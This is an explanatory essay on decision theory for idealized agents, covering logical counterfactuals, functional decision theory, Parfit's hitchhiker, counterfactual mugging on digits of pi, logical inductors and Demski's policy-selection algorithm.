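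Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of updateless decision theory that gets a similar protection from the order of its search. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, with possible payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. If the proof system could prove that the agent avoids some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another that really does lead to the best outcome.

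An advantage of this method is that nobody has to tell the agent where it or its copies are in the world, because a proof about the whole world's code covers every copy. But the method works only if a proof exists. It gives no guidance when outcomes depend on chance, and the axioms may be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

The method also works only for an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a hypothetical program that always outputs "Low", where High, Medium and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is provable. If the search considers Medium before High, it picks Medium as the program's best option. Slepnev had already said that his approach explains counterfactuals about oneself but fails badly for other agents.

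Replacing proofs with probabilities, which Dai's original rule uses, would let the agent deal with chance. But the commenter on Slepnev's first post showed that it isn't enough for a source of probabilities about logic to give high ones to truths and low ones to falsehoods. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the agent is 99% sure that action 1 implies a return of 1 and that action 2 implies a return of 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. Yet it scores well for accuracy because both beliefs were true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Dai's "mathematical intuition" could therefore pass every test of truth and still mislead an agent about the options it turns down.

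### Intervening on the algorithm

Functional decision theory avoids the search for proofs by borrowing from causal decision theory. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent picks the action a that maximises

E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

Here V is the value of the outcome, E is the expectation, and x is what the agent has observed. The "do" operation sets the act to a in Pearl's causal graph, in the way described earlier. A functional agent picks the a that maximises

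E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a *node*, or point, in the graph. This node stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure on those inputs. The agent can include the node without knowing its value in advance.

The formula differs from the causal one in two ways. The agent intervenes on its algorithm's output instead of its physical act, and it uses its observations only to determine which node to intervene on, not to rule anything out. The algorithm's output on "heads" and its output on "tails" have different nodes. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the algorithm's node to the agent's act and to the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. Even if the agent is almost sure beforehand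 that it will take one box and that the box is full, it has no reason to take the second box, because when it imagines taking both, it also imagines a different prediction.

All of this depends on the graph G. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities supposing that it is true. Their example is the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They did not know how to define one, so they made the graph an input that somebody else has to supply. Pearl has explained how to infer causal links from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical links. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure that it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework.

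The agent can't avoid supposing that a fixed algorithm had a different output by asking "what if I used a different decision function?" Using a different function seems perfectly possible, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the function that the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine that the predictor's forecast changes as if the actual function had behaved like the substitute, which is impossible.

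Soares and Fallenstein point out that the graph-maker would have to recognise a copy of the agent's algorithm even if it were written in another programming language or its code were disguised. Suppose next that the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used for the copies, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. It gets this answer only if the graph has one arrow to the opponent from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance. Soares and Fallenstein do not know how to draw the graph for harder cases, such as an opponent whose algorithm never refers to the agent's but tends to agree with it, or one that relies on a rough model of the agent.

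The difficulty arises even in simple arithmetic. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay, lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. One is to keep the rest of arithmetic the same, but then subtracting equal amounts from both sides eventually gives 0 ≠ 0, and it follows that no number equals itself. Another is to suppose that addition works differently for some numbers. Functional decision theory does not specify which of these the agent should imagine.

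The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewing the theory, asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which might be true or false and so can have an ordinary probability. This looks promising for people, who don't know exactly how they make decisions, but it is less useful for a program that can read its own code, because the code determines what kind of agent the program is.

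### A driver in the desert

In *Operationalizing FDT*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, Vivek Hebbar tries to explain where the logical links come from and what intervening on a logical fact involves. He tests his answer on *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If her accuracy is the same for honest and dishonest passengers, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $10,990 and an agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $990,000. Once the agent is in the city, paying seems only to cost it money, so causal and evidential agents both refuse. They can foresee this, so they can't honestly promise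 to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

Hebbar uses rounder numbers, with 1,000 for being rescued and −1 for paying. In his graph, an arrow runs from the fact "my algorithm pays" to the driver's decision, which leads to "I am in town". The agent is already in town when it chooses, so it has observed something downstream of the node on which it intervenes. This never happens in an ordinary causal graph, because everything downstream of an act is still in the future.

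The definition of the intervention must therefore specify whether to cut the links coming into the node and whether to forget any downstream facts that the agent already knows. Pearl's version did not need to specify either. The table shows the results for all four combinations, using Hebbar's numbers and a driver who is almost never wrong.

| Incoming links | Known downstream facts | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
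|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Keep | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Cut | Forget | 999 | about 0 | Pay |
| Keep | Keep | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Keep | Forget | 999 | about 0 | Pay |

The third row is evidential decision theory. An agent that keeps the fact that it is in town pays only if it has committed itself in some other way, perhaps by adopting an updateless rule. If the agent forgets that fact, it pays whether or not it cuts the incoming links, so we can't use the hitchhiker problem to decide whether the definition should cut them.

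*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein, gives a version of a blackmail problem in which an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, may write to ask for $100 million. She writes only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving her letter, but not both. An evidential agent that gets the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Before the researcher decides whether to write, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, and an agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

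In Hebbar's logical version, the agent finds a proof instead of receiving a letter. The proof shows that the agent will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of dying, so if an agent cuts the incoming links, its choice makes no difference to whether it dies, and it keeps its $10. An agent that keeps the links treats burning the money as good news and burns it. Hebbar thinks it is unclear which agent is right. He notes that keeping the links also seems more likely to lead an agent to cooperate with distant strangers whose choices happen to correlate with its own.

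### Where the arrows come from

Hebbar defines the links by *conditional independence*. Two facts are independent given a third if an agent that knows the third would learn nothing more about either one from the other. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the agent's act are correlated, but an agent that already knew its algorithm's output would learn nothing more about the prediction by watching itself act. This fits a graph with arrows from the algorithm's output to both the prediction and the act. Causal graphs already encode such patterns for physical events, and Hebbar wants to use them for logical facts as well.

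The patterns do not always determine which way the arrows point. The same independence would hold if one arrow ran from the prediction to the algorithm's output and another from the output to the act. Hebbar acknowledges this but replies that realistic graphs contain so many other facts that some pattern among them will probably reveal the direction. That is plausible for a detailed model of the world, but less so for the sparse problems that decision theorists discuss. With a perfect predictor, one can infer either the prediction or the algorithm's output from the other with certainty, so the three facts alone do not show which of those two comes first.

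Facts the agent already knows pose another problem, because a fact with a probability of 0 or 1 is not correlated with anything. The agent has to return to a state of ignorance before it can look for patterns. Hebbar offers several solutions and does not settle on one. The agent could rewind its model of the world to an earlier time. If the model is a logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical sentences, the agent could go back to one of the algorithm's earlier steps. Or it could compare proofs, which works even for facts it already knows, and count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share some structure. Hebbar would extend this comparison to informal arguments, since people are often confident of a mathematical claim without a proof. He still wants to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitions about what causes what.

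In his final method, the agent guesses the graph intuitively and then corrects it until the patterns of independence fit. He says that a proper formalization would have to remove the guess. Until then, someone has to come up with a good graph, because his test can only reject bad ones.

Hebbar lists other limits. An agent of this kind pays in the hitchhiker problem, but not in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The agent forgets that it is in town because being there depends on its algorithm, but it keeps using the mathematical fact, which does not. Hebbar would have to add logical updatelessness as a separate rule. He also takes no position on the smoking case, which he finds extremely confusing.

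Agents that may exist in several copies raise another difficulty. Suppose a sleeper will wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. One popular way of updating gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more wakings, so the sleeper thinks tails twice as likely as heads. If she also reasons that her choice settles her bet at every waking, she counts the extra waking twice and will bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1, when the right odds are 2 to 1. Hebbar proposes that the agent never update on observations and let logical arguments change its probabilities only to some extent. He calls the result ugly, because the agent must treat a sum it does in its head differently from one it does on a calculator.

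### Whether there is a right answer

These attempts may keep running into trouble because there is no correct logical counterfactual to find, a possibility Demski and Garrabrant take seriously. They suggest that people find the five-and-ten problem easy because they look at it from outside. The person describing the problem starts with a universe that has a gap in it, then imagines different agents in the gap. This already settles how the payoff depends on the agent. An agent inside the universe can't observe any such gap.

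A comment on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* makes a related point. If a coin lands heads, an updateless agent can think of tails as what happened in another possible world, and some philosophers hold that such worlds are as real as this one. There is no possible world in which a digit of pi is different, so it is hard to say what an agent would be thinking about when it supposes that the digit is different.

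The same supposition can also be read in more than one way. Suppose a calculator in Paris had shown 7337 for 6288 + 1048. A repairer would imagine a fault in that one machine and expect a calculator in Tokyo to show 7336. Somebody wondering what would follow if the sum itself were different would imagine both machines showing 7337. Neither is making a mistake. An agent playing against its copy can read "what if I defected?" in the same two ways. On the repairer's reading, the copy still cooperates, and the agent does better by defecting. On the other reading, the copy defects too. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the second reading, so defenders of updateless and functional decision theory need a further argument for it.

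They can reply that every theory has to suppose impossible things about a deterministic agent, and that some of these suppositions are plainly bad. Hebbar imagines someone who simulates such an agent three times in identical circumstances and gives each copy the option of pressing a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one presses it, the agent loses $1. A causal agent that expects the other copies not to press the button imagines being the only one that does, and refrains to avoid losing $1. But all three copies must do the same thing, so the agent can't lose that dollar. Hebbar grants that functional agents also consider impossible cases, but finds theirs more reasonable.

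Yudkowsky and Soares add that people are good at this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent needs to know only how predictions of its behaviour would change if its own algorithm had a different output, so it does not need a theory of every impossible supposition.

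Demski and Garrabrant don't think that calling counterfactuals subjective removes the puzzle. A person who knows she will take the $10 may believe something strange about taking the $5, for instance that she would have to be blind to do it. She still thinks the $5 would be worse, and she takes the $10. The proof-based agent's beliefs about taking the $10 are equally strange, and they cost it $5. Even if no single counterfactual is correct, a theory should explain why her counterfactuals are good enough and the agent's are not.

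We can use the money to judge counterfactuals only if we already know what each choice would have paid. In Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a copy, we know this because the problem states that the predictor or the copy tracks the agent's algorithm. Proof search, the functional formula and both of Hebbar's operations that forget downstream facts then recommend the same choice. In his logical blackmail case, the agent has only a proof that two facts go together, with no explanation of why, and the two operations disagree. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a satisfactory general method for such cases exists, or even that the questions it would have to answer are meaningful.

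## Bets on mathematical facts

Suppose Omega plays its game with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi in place of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Omega announces that the digit is 8, and the agent calculates the digit and also gets 8.

Before doing the calculation, the agent gives each parity a probability of one half, so paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, as with the coin. But a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, whereas once the agent knows that the 10,000th digit of pi is even, it knows that the world in which Omega pays is mathematically impossible. An agent with *logical updatelessness* still hands over the $100, because it chooses its policy as if certain logical facts were unknown, even after learning them.

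### What Omega has to work out

The next digit is 5, so in a game with that digit Omega has to decide whether to pay. This depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even, which Omega cannot learn by simply running the agent's program. For example, a sly agent could compute the digit and pay only if it is odd. This agent never has to pay, because Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd, but its program still returns "pay" when run unmodified on this digit.

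Omega can catch the sly agent by editing its program to use the answer "even" wherever it would compute the digit's parity, then running the edited version. The sly agent now refuses and gets no reward. The edited program involves no contradiction, since it is an ordinary program with a fixed answer in place of a calculation. The coin game is easier for Omega because the agent receives the result of the toss as an input, so Omega only has to change that input.

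Some versions of the game don't require supposing that a mathematical fact is different. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* pointed out that if the agent doesn't check the digit for itself, Omega can test it by lying about the digit. If Omega tosses a coin to decide which digit to use, the agent can treat the toss as the uncertain event, which turns the game back into the original one. The hard version is when the agent knows which digit is at stake and calculates it itself.

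### Whether to pay

The argument for paying starts from the agent's position before it calculates the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013; MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes a weak agent that must write a stronger one. Suppose only the stronger agent can compute the digit, and the weak agent keeps whatever the stronger one earns. The weak agent only has to decide whether the stronger one will pay when asked. Choosing to pay is in effect accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The weak agent accepts because it considers odd and even equally likely. A stronger agent that then refuses to pay goes against what its creator wanted, and an agent that refuses after doing the calculation goes against its earlier self in the same way.

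The notes don't recommend ignorance in general. An agent offered an ordinary bet on the digit's parity should compute the digit and take the winning side. With $100 at stake and even odds, guessing has an expected gain of zero, while computing the digit wins $100. The bet pays only according to the true digit, so the agent loses nothing by using what it knows.

On the other side, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concedes that the agent seems to be paying because 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter there tried to explain how mathematics differs. In the usual updateless calculation, the agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where in the collection it might be, so it can go on valuing the other worlds. When it makes a mathematical discovery, it learns something about the collection itself, in this case that no world in it ever had an odd 10,000th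 digit. The agent then has two valuations of the same policy, one from before the discovery and one from after, and the theory has no rule for balancing them. The commenter leaned towards not paying. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the verdict on the coin carries over automatically, though it doesn't establish that the agent should follow the later valuation.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski makes a related distinction. In some problems, an agent that keeps to its old policy does better in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which the paying agent no longer believes are real. The claim that paying has the higher expected value therefore depends entirely on the prior.

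That prior has to cover how Omega chose the digit as well as the digit itself, because Omega might have looked for an even one. If the agent gives this a probability of r, and otherwise trusts Omega to have chosen blindly, paying is worth 4,950(1 − r) − 100r dollars more than refusing. The prize is so large that the agent should pay whenever r is below about 0.98. If the prize were $200, it should refuse once r exceeded one third. A commenter on *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a later post about how an agent's early beliefs could guide it, thought that trust in Omega was the only issue and that the difficulty of the calculation was irrelevant. But the disagreement would remain even with full trust, because the agent would still have to decide whether an impossible $10,000 should count.

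### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the *logical inductor* in 2016. It could supply the probabilities that Dai's rule left to a "mathematical intuition". *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents it as a way for an agent to judge how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before the agent has a proof either way.

The inductor works like a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the inductor's probability for the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and announces them. The traders are strategies for buying and selling that a computer can work out in *polynomial time*, which means roughly that the computing time doesn't grow too fast as the days go by. The market counts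 as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This produces sensible probabilities. Assume that no efficient method can predict distant digits of pi, and suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is even" at 60 cents for those digits. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 60 cents a share and paying out $1 on about half of them. She would gain 10 cents a share on average, so her total gain would grow without limit. The definition rules this out, so the price has to approach 50 cents. For the same reason, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Once a theorem settles a digit, the price of its shares moves towards zero or $1.

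The definition relaxes an old test of rationality, which a reasoner passes if nobody can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose. A bookmaker who knows a digit of pi that the reasoner doesn't can sell it a single bet that is certain to lose, so only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient strategy can exploit the reasoner indefinitely. An inductor can therefore be unsure of a digit of pi, and it obeys the ordinary laws of probability only in the limit.

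Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build such a market. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. They combine the traders into a "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and set prices at which the supertrader does not trade. The method is computable but very inefficient, and its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. An inductor is also not a decision rule, and it can still mislead an agent about the options the agent rejects. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that bets on the outcomes of rejected options are void, so a rich trader can keep betting on false predictions about them without losing money.

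### A later self that knows more mathematics

An inductor prices a distant digit's parity at 50 cents before anyone has computed it, so the agent might use those early prices as its prior. *Two Major Obstacles* explains why this is harder than it sounds, using a problem about keeping a secret. The agent takes either $5 or $10. It knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large bonus, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. With a $100 bonus and equal odds of 0 and 1, an agent that takes the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = $57.50, while an agent that always takes the $10 averages $10.

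An agent that relies on its inductor's current prices learns to take the $10 nearly every time. When the bit is 0, it has no bonus to gain, and when the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would have done on 0. Poker players handle this problem by accepting a small loss on some hands so that their play doesn't reveal the others. A Bayesian agent can work this out by going back to its prior for the bit and choosing a policy. An inductor has no such prior, because its prices change through trading, not by ruling out possibilities from an original list. Its earliest prices may also be very poor estimates.

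Garrabrant described a further difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the models where updateless decision theory works, the agent already knows all of mathematics and learns only from observation. It never becomes more capable than it is at the start, and it can write a table of answers for every observation that its later selves only have to look up. An agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't list everything its later selves might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run. It is then handing control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

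Garrabrant compares this to a person building an AI system more capable than they are and wanting it to carry out their wishes. For the agent's earlier and later selves never to disagree, they need a shared centre of control simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the later selves must use their greater abilities to serve it. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This is easy for a single game that the agent knows about beforehand, because the early self can write "pay if Omega asks", but it cannot write such a rule for a game it never thought of.

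*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* suggests that the later self should consult the early self instead of looking up its answers. The early self's beliefs would then be an algorithm that answers a new question after thinking for a time proportional to the question's length. "The trillionth digit of pi" is a short phrase, so the early self would not have time to compute the digit. It would assign each parity a probability of one half and advise paying. If Omega used the third digit, the early self would know it at once and advise refusing. It would also advise refusing if Omega used a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, however distant the entry. If Omega spent months spelling out "the billionth digit" as one plus one plus one and so on, the agent could compute the digit in the meantime and refuse to pay.

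Ordinary inductors can't answer questions in this way. Their traders may consult the price of any sentence before betting on another, so you can't compute one price without computing the rest. The post lets traders consult only prices from the same day or earlier, and only for sentences no longer than the one they are betting on. Each price then depends on only finitely many others, and the early self can compute it on request. The post leaves some technical obstacles unsolved, but its time limit does specify how ignorant the agent should be, although it is odd for this to depend on how concisely Omega talks.

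### Universal inductors

An earlier attempt to give inductors a prior used a *universal inductor*, which is a logical inductor that receives no theorems. Its prices form a proper probability distribution on every day, and an agent can add theorems later by ordinary updating. The agent could therefore set its theorems aside, use the universal inductor to compare policies that specify a response to every list of theorems it might have received, and apply the best policy to its actual list.

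The approach fails, as *Two Major Obstacles* acknowledges. A universal inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory it is dealing with, which differs from uncertainty about what a particular calculation returns. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a very long stretch and then diverges takes more code to describe. Inductors favour simple sequences, so a powerful one that has seen enough of pi's early digits assigns high probability to the true later digits, even if nobody has told it that the number is pi.

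Suppose Omega offers $2 if the digit has one parity and asks for $1 if it has the other. If the agent assigns probability p to the rewarding parity, a policy of paying is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars, so the agent adopts it when p is above one third. When the digit has the rewarding parity, a sufficiently powerful universal inductor puts p near 1. The agent then adopts the policy, nearly certain that it won't have to pay, and collects $2 if Omega's prediction follows the policy. When the digit has the other parity, p is near 0 and the agent refuses to pay.

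The agent could hardly do better, but it does so well because it knows the digit, which a logically updateless agent was supposed to ignore. The calculation also uses the probabilities that the inductor reaches after unlimited time, whereas the puzzle concerns digits that an inductor can't predict in a limited time because they are too hard for it to compute.

### Averaging over many games

Demski tried a different approach in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). The agent treats its game as one in an infinite series, such as the games Omega could play with successive digits of pi. About half the digits are even, so an agent that always pays averages about $4,950 a game, compared with nothing for one that always refuses.

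Demski's agent has a finite list of strategies. For each game, it works out what every strategy would have averaged over the series so far. It switches strategies only if another has done better than its current one by more than a fixed margin. Without the margin, it might go back and forth forever between two strategies that were almost equally good.

Demski proves that the agent's long-run average will come within the margin of the best strategy on its list if each strategy's average settles to a fixed value and the effects of early mistakes fade. Once the averages have settled, no other strategy's average can rise above the current one's by more than the margin, so the agent stops switching. The proof does not cover cases in which one early decision matters forever, and the agent ignores such lasting effects when it chooses. Demski also assumes that the agent can reliably tell what each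 strategy would have earned, so his method relies on a solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals.

To pay, this agent only has to act as if it did not know which game in the series it was playing. It does not have to imagine that an even digit is odd. But its choice depends on the series. If the series contains only the games with even digits, paying loses $100 on average and refusing loses nothing, so the agent refuses, even though its situation is the same. Demski compares the choice of series to the choice of a prior and suggests preferring the broader series unless there is a reason not to. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but an agent that has computed the digit can always describe its game as one of those with even digits. The original question, why the agent should not use that knowledge, therefore remains unanswered for its choice of series.

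### Whether the impossible world is well defined

Omega's method of editing programs works if the agent computes the digit in one identifiable place, but a logical inductor has no such place. Its traders include every efficient strategy, so some compute the digit by well-known methods, some by methods that nobody has invented yet, and some in encrypted form. Others estimate it by random sampling, or check their own work and report an error if anyone has tampered with it. To get the false digit from every trader without triggering an error, Omega would have to change other mathematical facts to fit it, then further facts to fit those, until it had changed all of mathematics.

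Omega could instead edit only the most obvious calculations, but then the result depends on which ones it finds. For example, two agents might both compute correctly that the digit is odd. Agent A uses obscure methods that Omega overlooks, so in Omega's edited run, A still finds that the digit is odd. Since Omega is asking for money anyway, A concludes that the situation is hypothetical and pays, because the payment isn't real. Agent B uses standard methods, which Omega edits, so B becomes convinced that the digit is even and refuses to pay. Omega gives A $10,000 and B nothing.

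Yet A and B would act alike in every game that could really take place. If Omega asked them for money over an even digit, both would see that it was even and refuse. They get different rewards only because they do the same calculation by different methods. A sceptic about logical updatelessness can conclude that the problem is unfair, and that there is no fact about what an agent would do if the digit were different. An agent that knew which calculations Omega would edit could rewrite itself to collect the reward, but it would be exploiting Omega's method rather than following a general principle.

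One way to defend the problem is to give Omega a better method. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both trivially true. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* proposed that Omega should believe whichever statement has a much shorter proof. If the agent's code plainly says to pay when asked, there is a short proof that it pays, while a proof that it refuses has to show that the digit is odd. The proposal fails if the digit's parity is very easy to prove, because the agent may be unable to make the right proof the shorter one. Perhaps only facts that are harder to prove than simple facts about the agent should count as logical coins.

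A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a model along these lines. The agent can find short proofs. Omega can find medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent, and the digit's parity has only a long proof. The agent compares its options by adding up what each leads to on an even digit and on an odd one:

1. There is a short proof that paying leads to −$100 on an even digit and $10,000 on an odd one, which makes $9,900.
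2. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded a refuser. Omega would then need a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even.
3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the digit is odd.
4. No medium-length proof can show this, so the agent never finds a better total for refusing, and it pays.

The commenter was not satisfied with this result. The agent can't prove that the parity is hard to prove, so it can't work out what would happen if it refused, and it pays only because it has no proof about that alternative. Another participant replied that an agent that used probabilities could do better, since it might judge from experience, or from the assumptions behind modern cryptography, that a digit was hard to compute.

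The sceptic's objection applies to one way of predicting agents, but the puzzle remains in a version of the game that needs no edited programs. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about the digit's parity on Monday, and that everybody can compute it on Tuesday. On Monday, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 on Tuesday if the digit proves to be even. This is an ordinary conditional probability, because an even digit has a probability of one half on Monday. On Tuesday, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q if the digit is odd, and the agent may pay $1 if it is even. If Omega predicts well, a payer's expected gain on Monday is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and a refuser's is zero. An agent that finds an even digit on Tuesday still has to decide whether to pay for the sake of a world it now knows to be impossible.

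### Looking before choosing a policy

The sceptic also argues that an agent should sometimes learn a fact before it settles on a policy. In one example, Omega asks the agent for $1 if a bit is 0. If the bit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0. Before the game, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first bit 75% of the time.

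An agent that always pays gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks at the auxiliary bit can do better. If the bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it is 0, the policy is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, so the agent should refuse and get nothing. Each case has a probability of one half, so the agent that looks gains $0.625 on average.

This result assumes that when Omega's bit is 1 and Omega asks what the agent would have done on 0, the auxiliary bit stays as it really was. Suppose Omega instead changes the auxiliary bit to 0 as well. Omega then always sees the looking agent refuse, and never rewards it. The agent still pays $1 when the auxiliary bit is 1 and Omega's bit is 0, which happens one time in eight. It therefore loses $0.125 on average, whereas always paying would earn it $0.50.

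The first result holds more generally. If Omega keeps some information fixed when it imagines the alternative, an agent can't lose on average by learning that information before choosing its policy, provided nobody penalises it for looking. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the policy it would have chosen in ignorance, and sometimes it can choose a better one. So in a game about the 10,000th digit of pi, an agent should use all the mathematics that Omega keeps fixed and set aside only what Omega changes. On this view, the agent sets facts aside to influence Omega's calculation and does not need to care about impossible worlds. However, the proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it does not strictly apply to a logical inductor. The agent must also know what Omega changes.

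A defender of paying can accept the example. Before it looks, the agent would choose to look, so its earlier and later selves agree. They disagree only about facts that Omega changes. For those facts, a commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* relied on the argument from dynamic inconsistency, and added that an agent able to rewrite itself would soon abandon a theory under which it should refuse. Demski and two colleagues have since sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including those that follow several versions of updateless decision theory, keep their properties over time.

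In reply to the commenter, Demski agreed that consistency over time is desirable but doubted that an agent with logical uncertainty can fully achieve it. The agent should be ignorant enough to pay Omega, but it must know enough to understand the game. If Omega's coin is whether a very large number is prime, the agent must decide how many quick primality tests to run before it judges the bet. It would be foolish to overlook that the number ends in 4, but enough tests would settle the question, and Demski sees no natural place to stop.

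Some people would rather give up consistency in bets on mathematical facts. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a commenter proposed that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money to Omega in games about digits of pi, but the commenter thought such games would be rare. The commenter also thought an agent that expected one could commit itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent to play for it.

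Soto replied that the same structure might turn up when agents bargain, since an agent can gain by ignoring what it could work out about the other side. He also doubted that commitments would solve the problem. They would help only if the agent made them before it had thought much about anything, and they might then be bad ones. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time before choosing its policy.

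## Fixing a policy before the logical facts are known

A logical inductor's price for a hard sentence starts as a guess and settles as proofs arrive. An agent that runs an inductor can consult it twice, for example before and after its prices for the 10,000th digit of pi settle. In *policy selection*, which Demski proposed in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent uses the early prices to choose a policy, which maps the later prices to an act. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gets many problems right without explaining why its answers are right.

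### The algorithm

Suppose the agent faces problem number n and has time to run its inductor for n days. Let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to day f(n).
2. It lists some candidate policies. Each is a program that takes the prices of day n as its input and returns an act.
3. For each policy, it uses the prices of day f(n) to estimate the payoff it would get by adopting that policy.
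4. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks one at random.
5. It runs the inductor on to day n and gives the new prices to the policy.

One candidate policy is to take whichever act looks best by the later prices, so the agent can still choose to use everything it learns. Another is to pay Omega regardless of the later prices.

If m stands for f(n), the estimate in the third step is

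E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

Here E_m is the expectation under the market's prices on day m, U(x) is the payoff in problem x, and p is the policy. The formula refers to x because n may be too long to write in any sentence the market trades by day m. The agent therefore evaluates the policy for an unspecified problem in which it would choose its policy on day m. It should lose little by doing this, because the policy can use the real n when it runs.

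The random choices in the fourth step provide evidence about policies that the agent would otherwise never try. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent sometimes takes the $10 and gets $10, so its prices can't keep undervaluing that option. The early market must not be able to predict these choices, so Demski generates them with a calculation designed to foil predictions based on its prices.

The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most of the estimates would be poor, and the highest estimate would usually be too high by chance. A trader could profit by betting that all the top-rated policies would do worse than estimated. Demski expects such bets to correct the prices, as long as the list grows slowly enough for a trader to work out which policies are near the top.

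The third step requires the agent to suppose that it has adopted a policy. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an earlier post, Demski shows that this supposition is hard to define even without uncertainty about mathematics. In the problem, an agent may receive $1,000. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing and as bad for the agent as losing $100. Its prior gives a probability of 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money and a dance, and 0.1 to money without a dance.

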